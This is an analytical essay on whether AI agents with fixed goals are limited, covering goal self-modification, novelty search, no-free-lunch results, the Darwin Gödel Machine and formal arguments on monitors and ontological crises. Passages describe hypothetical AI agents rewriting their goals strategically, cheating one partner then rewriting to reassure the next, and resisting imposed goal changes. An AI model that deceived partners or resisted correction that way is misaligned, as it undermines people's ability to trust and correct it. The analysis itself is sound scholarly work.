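Suppose two agents will get $100 if they agree on how to split it, and nothing otherwise. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has the same preference, in which case neither gets anything. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could visibly start to hate green paperclips. The enemies might then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

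But an agent that can rewrite its goal may be harder to trust. Miller and colleagues point out that it has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it can cheat one partner and then rewrite itself to reassure the next. A second change can also undo the benefits of the first. In one of their scenarios, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each starts to value both products equally. Then they meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both give in, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser agreed to both changes and now works against its original goal. It could have avoided this by including in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse for paperclips.

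### Would an agent protect its goal?

In most situations, an agent seems to have good reason to keep its goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping the old goal will usually lead to more. Miller and colleagues accept this reasoning, and their examples are exceptions in which the agent's current goal is better served by changing it.

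Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Suppose a machine gives up its goal of making paperclips on Monday and makes none on Tuesday. It isn't failing to pursue its goal on Tuesday, because making paperclips is no longer its goal. So it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

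This may be right if having a goal only requires an agent to take suitable means while it has that goal. It doesn't apply to an agent that chooses by counting all the paperclips that will ever exist. On Monday, such an agent gives a lower score to any future in which it stops making paperclips, whatever it will want on Tuesday.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI could change its final goal simply by learning more about the world. One reason is that its understanding of the goal depends on what it believes. He discusses Steve Petersen's question of whether bent wires are still paperclips once a machine has used up all the paper and everyone who could clip it. A machine that decides they aren't will stop long before that point. A more technical definition would not settle the matter for good, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn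 out to be wrong. For example, nobody today would know how to carry out an instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released in burning.

Totschnig acknowledges that the goal may nominally stay the same in these cases. He therefore adds that a general AI would understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and that it would adopt only goals it considered valid.

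This last step works only if Totschnig also assumes that the machine cares whether its goals are valid. Otherwise, it might understand that no principle supports making paperclips and still make them, because its actions depend only on how many paperclips they lead to. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström similarly replied that if a machine did this, its goal had always been to maximise paperclips only until it found something worthier.

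Häggström's answer keeps the argument consistent but makes it less informative about real machines. Like Charlie Steiner's remark about programmed-in dynamics, his answer fits any change of goal, so we can predict little about what a machine will do from the claim that "it will keep its final goal". Totschnig could be right that the systems people build will revise what they pursue, but he doesn't identify any task that a machine must fail if its goal stays the same.

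### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The machine can also complete the trade without changing its goal. Instead of asking in spring which act leads to the most paperclips, it can compare whole policies before winter:

| Policy if the dealer leaves her clips | What the dealer does | Paperclips at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 | leaves nothing | 0 |
| Return 60 | leaves 100 | 40 |

A machine that chooses the better policy and sticks to it ends with 40 paperclips, like the machine that rewrote its utility function. But it still values only paperclips, and it returns 60 because returning them is part of the policy that produces the most paperclips. On this view, the decision rule limited the act-by-act machine. A machine that starts out deciding act by act has a reason to replace its decision rule beforehand, as does the agent in Demski and colleagues' coin-toss example.

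Miller and colleagues consider a related puzzle. If a new utility function leads to behaviour that is better by the old one, why doesn't the agent just adopt the behaviour and keep the old function? They answer that the best behaviour may include changing the utility function. In their example, a villain with a "neuroscanner" will destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its goal. This answer works for the villain case, but the dealer case doesn't need it, because the dealer only cares whether she gets her 60 paperclips back. Miller and colleagues mention the choice between decision theories but deliberately leave it aside.

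Philosophers disagree about whether it would be rational to return the 60 paperclips in spring, when the machine has nothing left to gain. David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in one's interests to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects this view. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. He protects himself by becoming a person who ignores threats, and his companion can see this. But in a momentary lapse, his companion threatens to kill them both unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition but would be irrational to ignore this threat, since doing so would kill him.

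Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition might have saved the person's life earlier, and the revised view would then still imply that he should refuse the coconut and die. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the time of acting, but then he could no longer defend keeping a promise after its benefits have arrived, which is the machine's situation in spring.

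Parfit and Gauthier agree that an agent can benefit from having such a disposition. They disagree only about whether acting on it is rational, and the machine gets its 40 paperclips in either case. The dispute affects what the machine can achieve only if the machine cannot do anything that is irrational under its own theory. A machine with that limit that accepted Parfit's view would have to change itself before winter so that it could repay in spring.

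A policy of ignoring threats is also riskier than a policy of repaying debts. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the kidnapper will make and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Häggström thinks the machine should obey under the two classical decision theories, causal and evidential. It seems the machine should refuse under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach meant partly to make agents immune to blackmail. An agent known to refuse may never receive such a threat, but if the kidnapper makes the threat anyway, refusing leads to far fewer paperclips.

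A machine that gives away 60 paperclips may care about something besides paperclips, since, as the previous section explained, many utility functions can fit the same behaviour. It might choose policies by counting paperclips, or it might dislike breaking its word. To distinguish these two machines, suppose another dealer leaves 100 paperclips with anyone who promises to return 60, and never checks whether they will. The machine that counts paperclips will promise and then keep all 100, while the one that dislikes breaking its word will return 60. Someone who wants a partner that keeps its promises even to people who cannot predict it therefore has a reason to look for the second machine.

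### States that trying prevents

Elster (1981), in *States that are Essentially by-products*, discusses states that can come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. Trying to bring them about prevents them. In one of his examples, someone who carefully follows a plan to be spontaneous isn't being spontaneous. Elster calls it a fallacy to aim at such states just because they are desirable.

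Forgetting often works in a similar way for people. Someone who tries to forget an embarrassing remark has to think about it to check whether she still remembers it. In the chapter *States that are essentially by-products* of *Sour Grapes*, Elster considers the objection that people could reach such states indirectly, with the help of some technology. In Parfit's example, a man learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to make him believe that he is healthy. The hypnotist also has to make him forget the visit, because otherwise he would know that the belief was false.

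Whether a task requires an indirect route depends on how a mind works. A person may need a distraction or a hypnotist to forget something, but a program can delete a file. If a customer pays a paperclip maximiser in wire to forget a secret design, it has a good reason to delete the design and can do so immediately. It may also have to delete any notes from which it could reconstruct the design.

It is less clear whether the machine can be spontaneous. It could set a timer to go off at a random moment, erase its memory of having done so, and then open whichever box occurs to it when the timer rings. This works if being spontaneous means having no plan in mind at that moment. But if it means that no earlier plan led to the act, no agent can arrange to be spontaneous, though the machine could still be so by accident while doing something else. All of this holds whether or not the machine's goal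 can change.

Some projects are contradictory. Elster mentions the wish to be well known as an anonymous donor. No indirect method can fulfill this wish, because a donor whom everyone knows is not anonymous.

### Tasks that exclude an agent by definition

The task "value staples for their own sake" is not contradictory, but a machine that values only paperclips cannot do it. The machine could rewrite itself to value staples, but then it would no longer value only paperclips. Whatever its abilities, the way we have described it rules out success, just as the definition of "bachelor" rules out married people.

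This task doesn't support the fixity claim either, because a machine that has always had the goal of making staples can do it without ever changing its goal. The fixity claim needs a task that every fixed-goal agent fails:

| Task | A machine that always values only paperclips | Some other agent with a fixed goal | Some agent that can change its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the dealer to leave her clips | can do it | can do it | can do it |
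| Be well known as an anonymous donor | cannot | cannot | cannot |
| Value staples for their own sake | cannot | can do it | can do it |
| Replace its goal with another | cannot | cannot | can do it |

Only the last task is impossible for every fixed-goal agent but possible for some other agents, and that is true by definition. Being unable to do it can still have practical consequences. Suppose a collector offers 1,000 new paperclips to any machine that permanently gives up its goal, and can check whether it has done so. A paperclip maximiser that would otherwise make 400 paperclips should accept. A machine that cannot change its goal will get only 400, and choosing whole policies won't help it, because the collector rewards the change itself. But another collector could just as easily offer 1,000 paperclips only to machines that cannot change their goals.

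## Does aiming at a fixed objective keep search from finding some solutions?

An agent may also fail because it judges every step by how close that step brings it to the goal. Lehman and Stanley make this argument in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) about searches that generate many candidate designs, score each one by its closeness to an objective, and build on the highest scorers. They suggest in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved". The argument does not depend on undecidability or on other people's predictions.

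The steps leading to an ambitious goal often don't look like progress towards it. Someone caught in a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when they pull, has to push their fingers together to escape, which at first seems to make things worse. A paperclip machine that scored every invention by how many paperclips it produced would discard the first electric motor, which made none. Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate designs that lead to a solution *stepping stones*. They call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the objective in a reasonable time.

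### How novelty search works

Their alternative, *novelty search*, scores a candidate by how different its behaviour is from what the search has already produced. For a robot that has to find its way through a maze, it works like this:

1. Choose a measure of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's position when its time runs out.
2. Create a population of robots, each with a small neural network as its controller, and run them all in the maze.
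3. Compare each robot's final position with those of the rest of the population and of an archive of earlier robots. The robot's novelty is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

   ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the *i*th nearest neighbour of *x*.

4. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a certain threshold.
5. Let the most novel robots reproduce, with random changes to their networks. Some changes add neurons and connections, so more complex behaviour becomes possible over time.
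6. Stop if a robot has reached the goal. Otherwise, run the new robots and repeat the comparison.

Suppose *k* is 3. A robot that ends up in a crowded corner, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 2. One that reaches an empty room, at distances of 20, 25 and 30, has a novelty of 25 and is much more likely to reproduce, even if the room is further from the goal. (The maze experiments used squared distances.) The program uses the goal only as a stopping condition.

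Lehman and Stanley use the example of a two-legged robot to explain why rewarding new behavior need not lead to endless wandering. At first, the search rewards the robot for falling over in new ways. Once it has tried the simple ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new, and eventually it has to walk.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two other searches, one that scored robots by their final straight-line distance from the goal and one that scored them at random. All three used the same evolutionary algorithm and settings. They ran each search 40 times on each of two mazes, evaluating up to 250,000 robots per run. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, but in the hard maze a robot had to go much further out of its way to avoid them.

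| How the search scored robots | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search was also faster on the medium maze, averaging 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for the search that scored closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, scoring closeness was no more useful than scoring at random.

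Novelty search also did better in 50 runs with a simulated two-legged robot. It produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the search rewarded distance. Lehman and Stanley report that Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) describes 100 runs of each method in an even more deceptive maze. Scoring by the objective never solved it, novelty search solved it 48 times, and a method that rewards unexpected behaviour solved it 67 times.

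These results are strong evidence against scoring robots by straight-line distance in such mazes. But that distance is only a stand-in for the goal of reaching the end. A score based on distance along the corridors would not reward robots for entering dead ends, although whoever wrote it would have to know the maze.

Novelty search also depends on a suitable environment and measure of behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley treated all robots at the same straight-line distance from the goal as behaving alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. They also removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could do something new just by wandering off in a different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2, which was not a significant difference. They warn against concluding that novelty search is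 simply better than aiming at an objective.

### Picbreeder

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to human discovery. One of their main examples is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Each picture came from a small neural network that calculated a colour for every position. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced variations of them. Most such networks draw meaningless blobs, but users found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull. They had no set target, so a user who was breeding pictures of eggs and saw something like a teapot could start breeding teapots.

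In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve some of these pictures again by making them the objective, in runs of up to 30,000 generations. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on novelty search, reports that the new versions never became as sophisticated as the originals. Stanley's explanation is that the skull's ancestors did not look like skulls, so a search that scored resemblance to a skull discarded them.

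This comparison favors Picbreeder's users, because they never had to produce that particular skull. If they had bred a different striking picture, it could have become the example instead. Finding some interesting picture is much easier than finding one that someone else chose in advance. A fairer test would give both kinds of search the same target beforehand, as the maze experiments did.

Kumar and colleagues also show that a different search method, gradient descent, can reach the skull when the skull is the objective. They trained a network to give the right colour at every position, and its image looked identical to the original. This worked only after they converted the evolved network's structure into a standard layered form. Gradient descent also had a finished skull to copy, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have discovered one.

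Kumar and colleagues were interested in how the two networks differed internally. In the Picbreeder network, separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth, and mostly the same parts of the network produce both sides of the skull. Changing a single weight (the strength of a connection) can open the mouth while the rest still looks like a skull. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this internal structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one concept in several unconnected places, and entangled because unrelated concepts interfere with one another.

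They suggest that training for a single objective tends to produce such networks, and that large models may have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the answer wrong every time when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that signs like this may become subtle or disappear in larger models.

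If Kumar and colleagues are right, training a network to draw one skull could make it worse at learning to draw a second. But their comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective, because Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and people selected them by eye, while gradient descent adjusted random weights in a network of fixed size. They say they are not arguing that Picbreeder's search is superior, and they acknowledge that other uses of gradient descent might avoid the problem. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), examines whether well-organised networks keep old skills while learning new ones. It again takes its well-organised networks from Picbreeder, so this comparison alone can't show whether the lack of a set objective made them well organised.

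An agent with a fixed goal can also value adaptable networks. A paperclip maximiser that expects to need many designs over the years has a reason to train its networks in whatever way makes them easiest to reuse.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result that might seem to support a more general limit on fixed objectives. They consider a finite set of candidates, each with one of finitely many possible values. A *problem* assigns a value to every candidate. A search method uses the values it has seen so far to choose which candidate to evaluate next, and never evaluates the same one twice. For any two methods *a* and *b*, and any values y₁, …, yₘ, the theorem is:

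Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, b),

where both sums run over every possible problem *f*, and P is the probability that the method finds exactly those values, in that order, in its first *m* evaluations. So if performance depends only on the values found, all methods perform equally well on average over all problems.

Suppose the workshop has three boxes, each of which either holds wire or is empty. There are eight possible arrangements, and the machine may open two boxes. Whichever unopened box it picks, half of the arrangements that fit what it has seen have wire in that box. It therefore finds wire in six of the eight arrangements, whether it opens the boxes from left to right or uses the first result to choose the second box. Choosing at random gives the same average.

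The no-free-lunch theorem applies equally to searches with and without a fixed objective, so it doesn't support the claim that fixed objectives limit search. It covers methods that change their objective halfway through, and it covers novelty search if we treat a robot's final position as the value returned by each evaluation. Averaged over all problems, undirected search does no better than aiming at an objective, so novelty search's gains on deceptive mazes are offset by losses on other problems.

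The theorem also does not imply that any solution is out of reach. The methods never repeat a candidate, so each eventually tries every candidate and finds the best one. They differ only in how soon they do so on particular problems.

Most of the problems in Wolpert and Macready's average have no pattern, so the average is a poor guide to real tasks. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that all methods do equally well on average over a smaller set of problems exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the values of any problem in the set among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. Maze tasks are unlikely to meet this condition, because robots with almost identical networks often finish in similar places, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. One method can therefore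 be better than another on average across mazes. But Wolpert and Macready point out that the existence of a pattern doesn't by itself justify choosing a particular method. Someone has to know what the pattern is and choose a method that uses it.

### When should an agent stop scoring by its goal?

The main reply to Lehman and Stanley is that an agent with a fixed goal can use novelty search as a means to that goal. The machine that returned the dealer's 60 paperclips kept its goal and changed only how it pursued it, and an agent in a deceptive maze can do the same. Lehman and Stanley's own program works this way. Its test for success is always whether a robot reaches the end of the maze, but it does not use this test to choose which robots reproduce.

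The agent still has to decide when to stop scoring by closeness to the goal. If the best score hasn't improved for a long time, the search may be in a dead end or making slow progress. Lehman and Stanley note that in general nobody can know how a search will turn out without running it.

An agent that doesn't know which method will work better can alternate between the two, evaluating one robot for each in turn, and stop when either succeeds. This takes at most about twice as many evaluations as the faster method would need alone. On the hard maze, novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded, so the combination would need at most about 70,000. Adding more methods increases the number of evaluations, and alternating doesn't help much when every method usually fails, as in the maze without outer walls.

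An agent can also be scored on both novelty and closeness to the goal. According to Lehman and Stanley, Mouret found that novelty alone produced solutions fastest, but combining the two produced more exact ones. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) describes Sugar Search, a method in which new behaviour emerges as a by-product of an objective function and the environment. It performed competitively with novelty search on the same mazes. So, at least in these mazes, an objective can encourage the exploration that scoring by straight-line distance prevents.

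Mazes may make this too easy, because the agent can test thousands of robots with little effort and recognise a solution at once. Ambitious goals can depend on discoveries whose relevance nobody sees for decades. For example, engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio long before anyone used them in electronic computers. An agent whose only goal was to build computers might never have paid for research on vacuum tubes.

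This is a serious practical difficulty, but it comes from not knowing which research will matter. An agent that knows some history can devote part of its resources to research with no obvious use, because such research has often turned out to be useful. Deciding how much to devote is hard, and the agent may get it wrong. An agent that can change its goal has difficulties too. If it came to care about radio instead of computers, it might develop vacuum tubes and never return to computers.

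### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent experiment shows how much a search with a fixed score can gain by keeping candidates that score badly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial, but it relies on tests instead of proofs.

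The program starts with one simple agent built around a language model, and the model never changes. In each round, the program chooses a parent agent from an archive. The parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, which then attempts a set of coding tasks. The new agent joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

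w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05. The program therefore favours high scores, but it sometimes returns to weak agents it has neglected.

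Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They compared the full program with three simpler versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
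| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the version that modifies the latest working agent as the one without open-ended exploration. It does very badly, but this is weak evidence about objectives, because that version must build on its latest agent even when an earlier one was much better. The version that always modifies the best agent is closer to the kind of search Lehman and Stanley criticise. The full program scored about 10 percentage points higher than that version on SWE-bench and 8 points higher on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so some of the steps to the best result looked like setbacks.

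The size of the advantage is uncertain. Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks, so 8 points is a difference of four tasks. The full program averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, but the paper gives only one figure for each of the other versions. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without the archive.

The objective was the same in all of these versions, and the full program did better because it also built on agents with lower scores. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a score for a whole *clade*, meaning an agent and its descendants. This gives credit to an agent that performs poorly but leads to better ones, as any score must to reward stepping stones. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other recent systems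 let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose, as future work, letting the set of tasks evolve along with the agents so that improvement is no longer tied to a single objective.

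## What would a rigorous version have to state?

None of the results so far shows that a fixed goal closes off a task that a changeable goal would leave open. To see what a proof would need, we can write the fixity claim as a theorem with three blanks:

∃t ∈ T such that (∀a ∈ F, *a* does not accomplish *t*) and (∃b ∈ C, *b* accomplishes *t*).

A rigorous version would have to specify a class F of agents with fixed goals, a comparison class C of agents whose goals can change, and a class T of tasks. It would then state that T contains a task that at least one agent in C accomplishes and no agent in F does. It is easy to choose classes that make this statement true, but much harder to choose them so that it is true because the goals in F are fixed.

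### Five requirements

The theorem must define which functions count as goals. If every function of the history counts, then each agent in C has a fixed-goal counterpart in F that behaves identically, as in the orchard example. The counterpart accomplishes whatever the original does, so the theorem is false for every task where only behaviour matters. A true version must exclude some functions, and the restriction must be clear, as in "goals that depend only on the number of paperclips". If the theorem covered only "genuine goals", a defender could dismiss the goal of any successful agent as a sham.

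"Accomplish" also needs a definition. A paperclip maximiser may be able to make a staple and still never make one. If "accomplish" means "do", every paperclip maximiser fails at making staples, and the theorem shows only that agents don't do what they have no reason to do. One remedy is to test each agent in a version of the task where success serves its goal, for example by giving the machine a metre of wire for each staple. If the agents in F have different goals, the reward has to vary, but everything else should stay the same. The definition also needs a deadline and a probability. In the hard maze, scoring robots by their closeness to the goal worked in 3 of 40 runs, which is a failure if the definition requires success at least half the time but a success if it requires only one.

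The order of the quantifiers matters too. A theorem saying only that each agent in F fails some task that some agent in C accomplishes wouldn't show that either class has an advantage, because for computable agents the same statement holds with F and C swapped. Lattimore and Hutter's construction proves both versions. For any computable agent *a*, it gives an environment in which *a* fails but another policy earns the full reward, and that policy can be followed by a fixed-goal agent or by one whose goal changes.

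The theorem must give agents in both classes the same computing time, memory, observations and access to random numbers. If C included incomputable agents and F did not, Rabin's game would make the theorem true, but because of a difference in computing power, not in goals. Smaller differences are easier to miss. For example, an agent that can switch among eight goals can use its current goal to store three bits, so a fair comparison gives the fixed-goal agent three extra bits of memory.

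Finally, the task must not refer to the agent's own code or motives. "Replace your goal with another" can meet every other requirement, but it separates the two classes only by definition. One way to check is to swap the agent for another that has different code but would behave identically in every situation. If the swap can turn failure into success, the task depends on something besides behaviour. The scrap dealer's trade passes this check because she reads the machine's program only to predict whether it will return her paperclips.

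Few true theorems could meet all these requirements. If the task depends only on behaviour, F must exclude some goals or restrict how its agents work. For example, F could contain only agents that choose each action by calculating which one best serves their goal, with a limit on computing time. The calculation might then take too long for some tasks, but the proof would also have to show that being able to change the goal makes the calculation faster.

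None of the main results from earlier sections meets every requirement. The "Goals" column shows whether each result uses agents' fixed goals to specify which ones fail.

| Result | Goals | Success defined | One task for the whole class | Equal resources | Ignores code and motives | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's environments | no | yes | no | yes | yes | each policy fails in a different environment |
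| Rabin's game with every opening | no | yes | yes | no | yes | winning takes an incomputable policy or random choices |
| Undecidable planning | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no program answers every question |
| Löb's theorem and successors | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | the demand for proof causes the failure |
| Markov rewards in the corridor | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | changing the goal adds a bit of memory |
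| The dealer's trade | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | fixed-goal machines that choose whole policies succeed |
| Novelty search in mazes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | a fixed-goal agent can use novelty search |
| Replacing one's own goal | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | true by definition |

Several writers have recently published formal arguments that seem to promise more.

### Environments that no agent can list

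*Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is part of the world needs a model that fits inside that world. The model therefore has to leave things out. In 2026, Sam Senchal argued that computability theory makes this gap between the model and the world permanent, and called the result *evaluation-domain incompleteness*. He compares the set of environments an agent can represent with the larger set its evaluations would have to cover to be reliable. His axioms are that the environment can carry out any computation, that the agent has limited resources, and that the agent is part of the environment. He also assumes that the consequences of some range of actions depend on this universal computation. He thinks this last assumption holds for language models on the open internet but not for chess.

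Senchal's theorem is that no program using only the agent's internal resources can list everything in the environment where the agent will work. The real environment therefore always differs from the modelled one. The proof is a diagonal construction in the style of Rice's theorem. Senchal infers that a monitor can reduce this difference but never eliminate it, because the monitor is a bounded agent too. He concludes that safety requires several methods, each covering what others miss.

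The theorem depends mostly on the assumption about consequences and on the definition of the set that no program can list. Universal computation is not enough to give such a set, because a program can list all programs, all their inputs and all their finite runs. But no program can list exactly those programs that run forever, for example. The theorem therefore needs some further property, such as "never leads to harm". The conclusion would then be that no agent can list all the harmless actions and nothing else.

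An agent rarely needs such a list. It can keep to actions whose consequences it can check, just as Melo and colleagues recommend building only from parts already proved safe.

Senchal also argues that any computable stand-in for the true objective must be badly wrong about some state of the environment, and that optimisation pushes the agent towards the states its model leaves out. The second claim needs its own support, because the stand-in could be badly wrong about a state the agent never reaches.

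The theorem applies to every bounded agent, whatever its goal. An agent whose goal changed would have the same gap in its model, and so would a human supervisor. The theorem therefore doesn't identify any class of agents that does better than fixed-goal agents.

The argument builds on Senchal's *Observer Theory and the Ruliad*, which used category theory to model observers who sample and combine information from a computational universe. Senchal published the new argument online and asked readers to find gaps or earlier proofs. In *About Observer Theory*, he describes this kind of public discussion as a form of open peer review, but such discussion does not guarantee that a specialist has checked the proof.

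### Agents that nobody can predict

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that a truly autonomous agent must be unpredictable from outside. The paper, a preprint by a single author, counts an agent as autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- It has internal states that do not depend only on its current input.
- It chooses actions partly by its own internal logic.
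- It can both observe and change its environment.

Azadi's Theorem 1 is that any autonomous agent that aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be *Turing-complete*, meaning it can carry out any computation. Theorem 2 is that some question about an autonomous agent's future is undecidable. Theorem 3 is that an undecidable system is *computationally irreducible* from at least some starting states, meaning nobody can predict it much faster than by simulating it.

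A thermostat is a counterexample to Theorem 2. Suppose it turns the heating on below 18 degrees, off above 21, and leaves it unchanged in between. At 20 degrees, its action depends on one bit of memory. It follows its own rule, and it measures and changes the temperature. It therefore seems to meet all three conditions, but its behaviour in an ordinary room is easy to predict.

The proof of Theorem 2 relies on Theorem 1. To prove Theorem 1, Azadi gives the agent enough internal states, and the right rules, to imitate a universal computer that uses the environment as its memory. This shows that some autonomous agents can be universal computers, but not that all of them are. The condition about arbitrary goals would exclude the thermostat, but Theorem 2 drops that condition. The formal statement of Theorem 1 also makes the condition stronger by requiring that the agent be able to *achieve*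 arbitrary goals. No agent can do that, since one possible goal is to walk through a door that never opens.

Theorem 3 has a different problem. Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable, but the proof assumes that the single question of what the system will do from some starting state is undecidable.

The definition of irreducibility is also too strict. It requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long, in bits, as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program is one such program, and its length stays the same however many steps it runs. A process that takes more and more steps on larger inputs therefore never meets the definition.

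Even with these gaps repaired, the result would concern what observers can predict and would not identify a task that the agent fails. Azadi treats unpredictability as part of autonomy, not as a handicap. The paper's basic model of an agent also includes a single goal condition, so its autonomous agents can have fixed goals. Azadi does not apply the theory to AI systems and says they can only simulate agency.

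### When a goal's terms stop making sense

A fixed goal might instead cause trouble because its meaning becomes unclear. An agent's utility function often refers to things in its model of the world, and a better model may not contain those things. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's *ontology* here is the set of objects and states in its model.

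Suppose the workshop machine's first model sorts bent wire into "clip" and "scrap", and neither ever turns into the other. The utility function assigns 1 to each clip and 0 to each piece of scrap. The machine then learns that clips made from soft wire spring open within a month. Its new model has three states: firm clip, soft clip and scrap. The old utility function has no entry for soft clips. They could be worth 1, because the machine used to count them as clips, or 0, because they soon become scrap, or something in between.

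The machine has to determine how much a soft clip is worth relative to a firm one before it can plan. If it can make either 50 firm clips or 80 soft ones in a day, it should make the soft ones only if each is worth more than 0.625 of a firm clip.

De Blanc considered looking for a mapping that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible, then using it to carry the utility function over. If we match "soft clip" with "clip", some clips turn into scrap, which never happened in the old model. If we match it with "scrap", the two models agree perfectly. Soft clips would then be worth nothing, although a customer who needs clips for only a week would value them.

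*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025) gives the more realistic example of a goal to cure cancer. According to the paper, people in 1950 treated cancer as a single disease, but researchers later learned that the word covers hundreds of different failures in genes and cells. Someone who still has the goal must decide what now counts as a cure. Better predictions do not settle this, because they concern what will happen, not which outcomes the goal refers to.

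That post explains an idea from a research programme called Axionic Agency. McFadzean (2025), in *No-Go Results for Goal-Based and Weak-Invariant Alignment*, states a theorem from the same programme. It concerns reflective agents, which can examine and revise their own models, and two further notions. An *admissible refinement* is a permitted improvement to the agent's model. A *privileged anchor* is anything that holds a term's meaning in place from outside, such as an authority's ruling or a term whose reference can never change. The theorem says that no fixed final goal can serve as a stable target for aligning such agents if they have no privileged anchors. The proof has five steps:

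1. A fixed goal has to keep its meaning when the agent refines its model.
2. Refinement alters the structures that give the goal's terms their meaning.
3. Without anchors, there are limits on how the agent can translate old terms into new ones, but the translation need not preserve their meaning.
4. So the agent cannot keep "the same goal" through its refinements.
5. Any attempt to force the goal to stay the same relies on something the theorem forbids, such as an anchor, outside oversight or a return to the old model.

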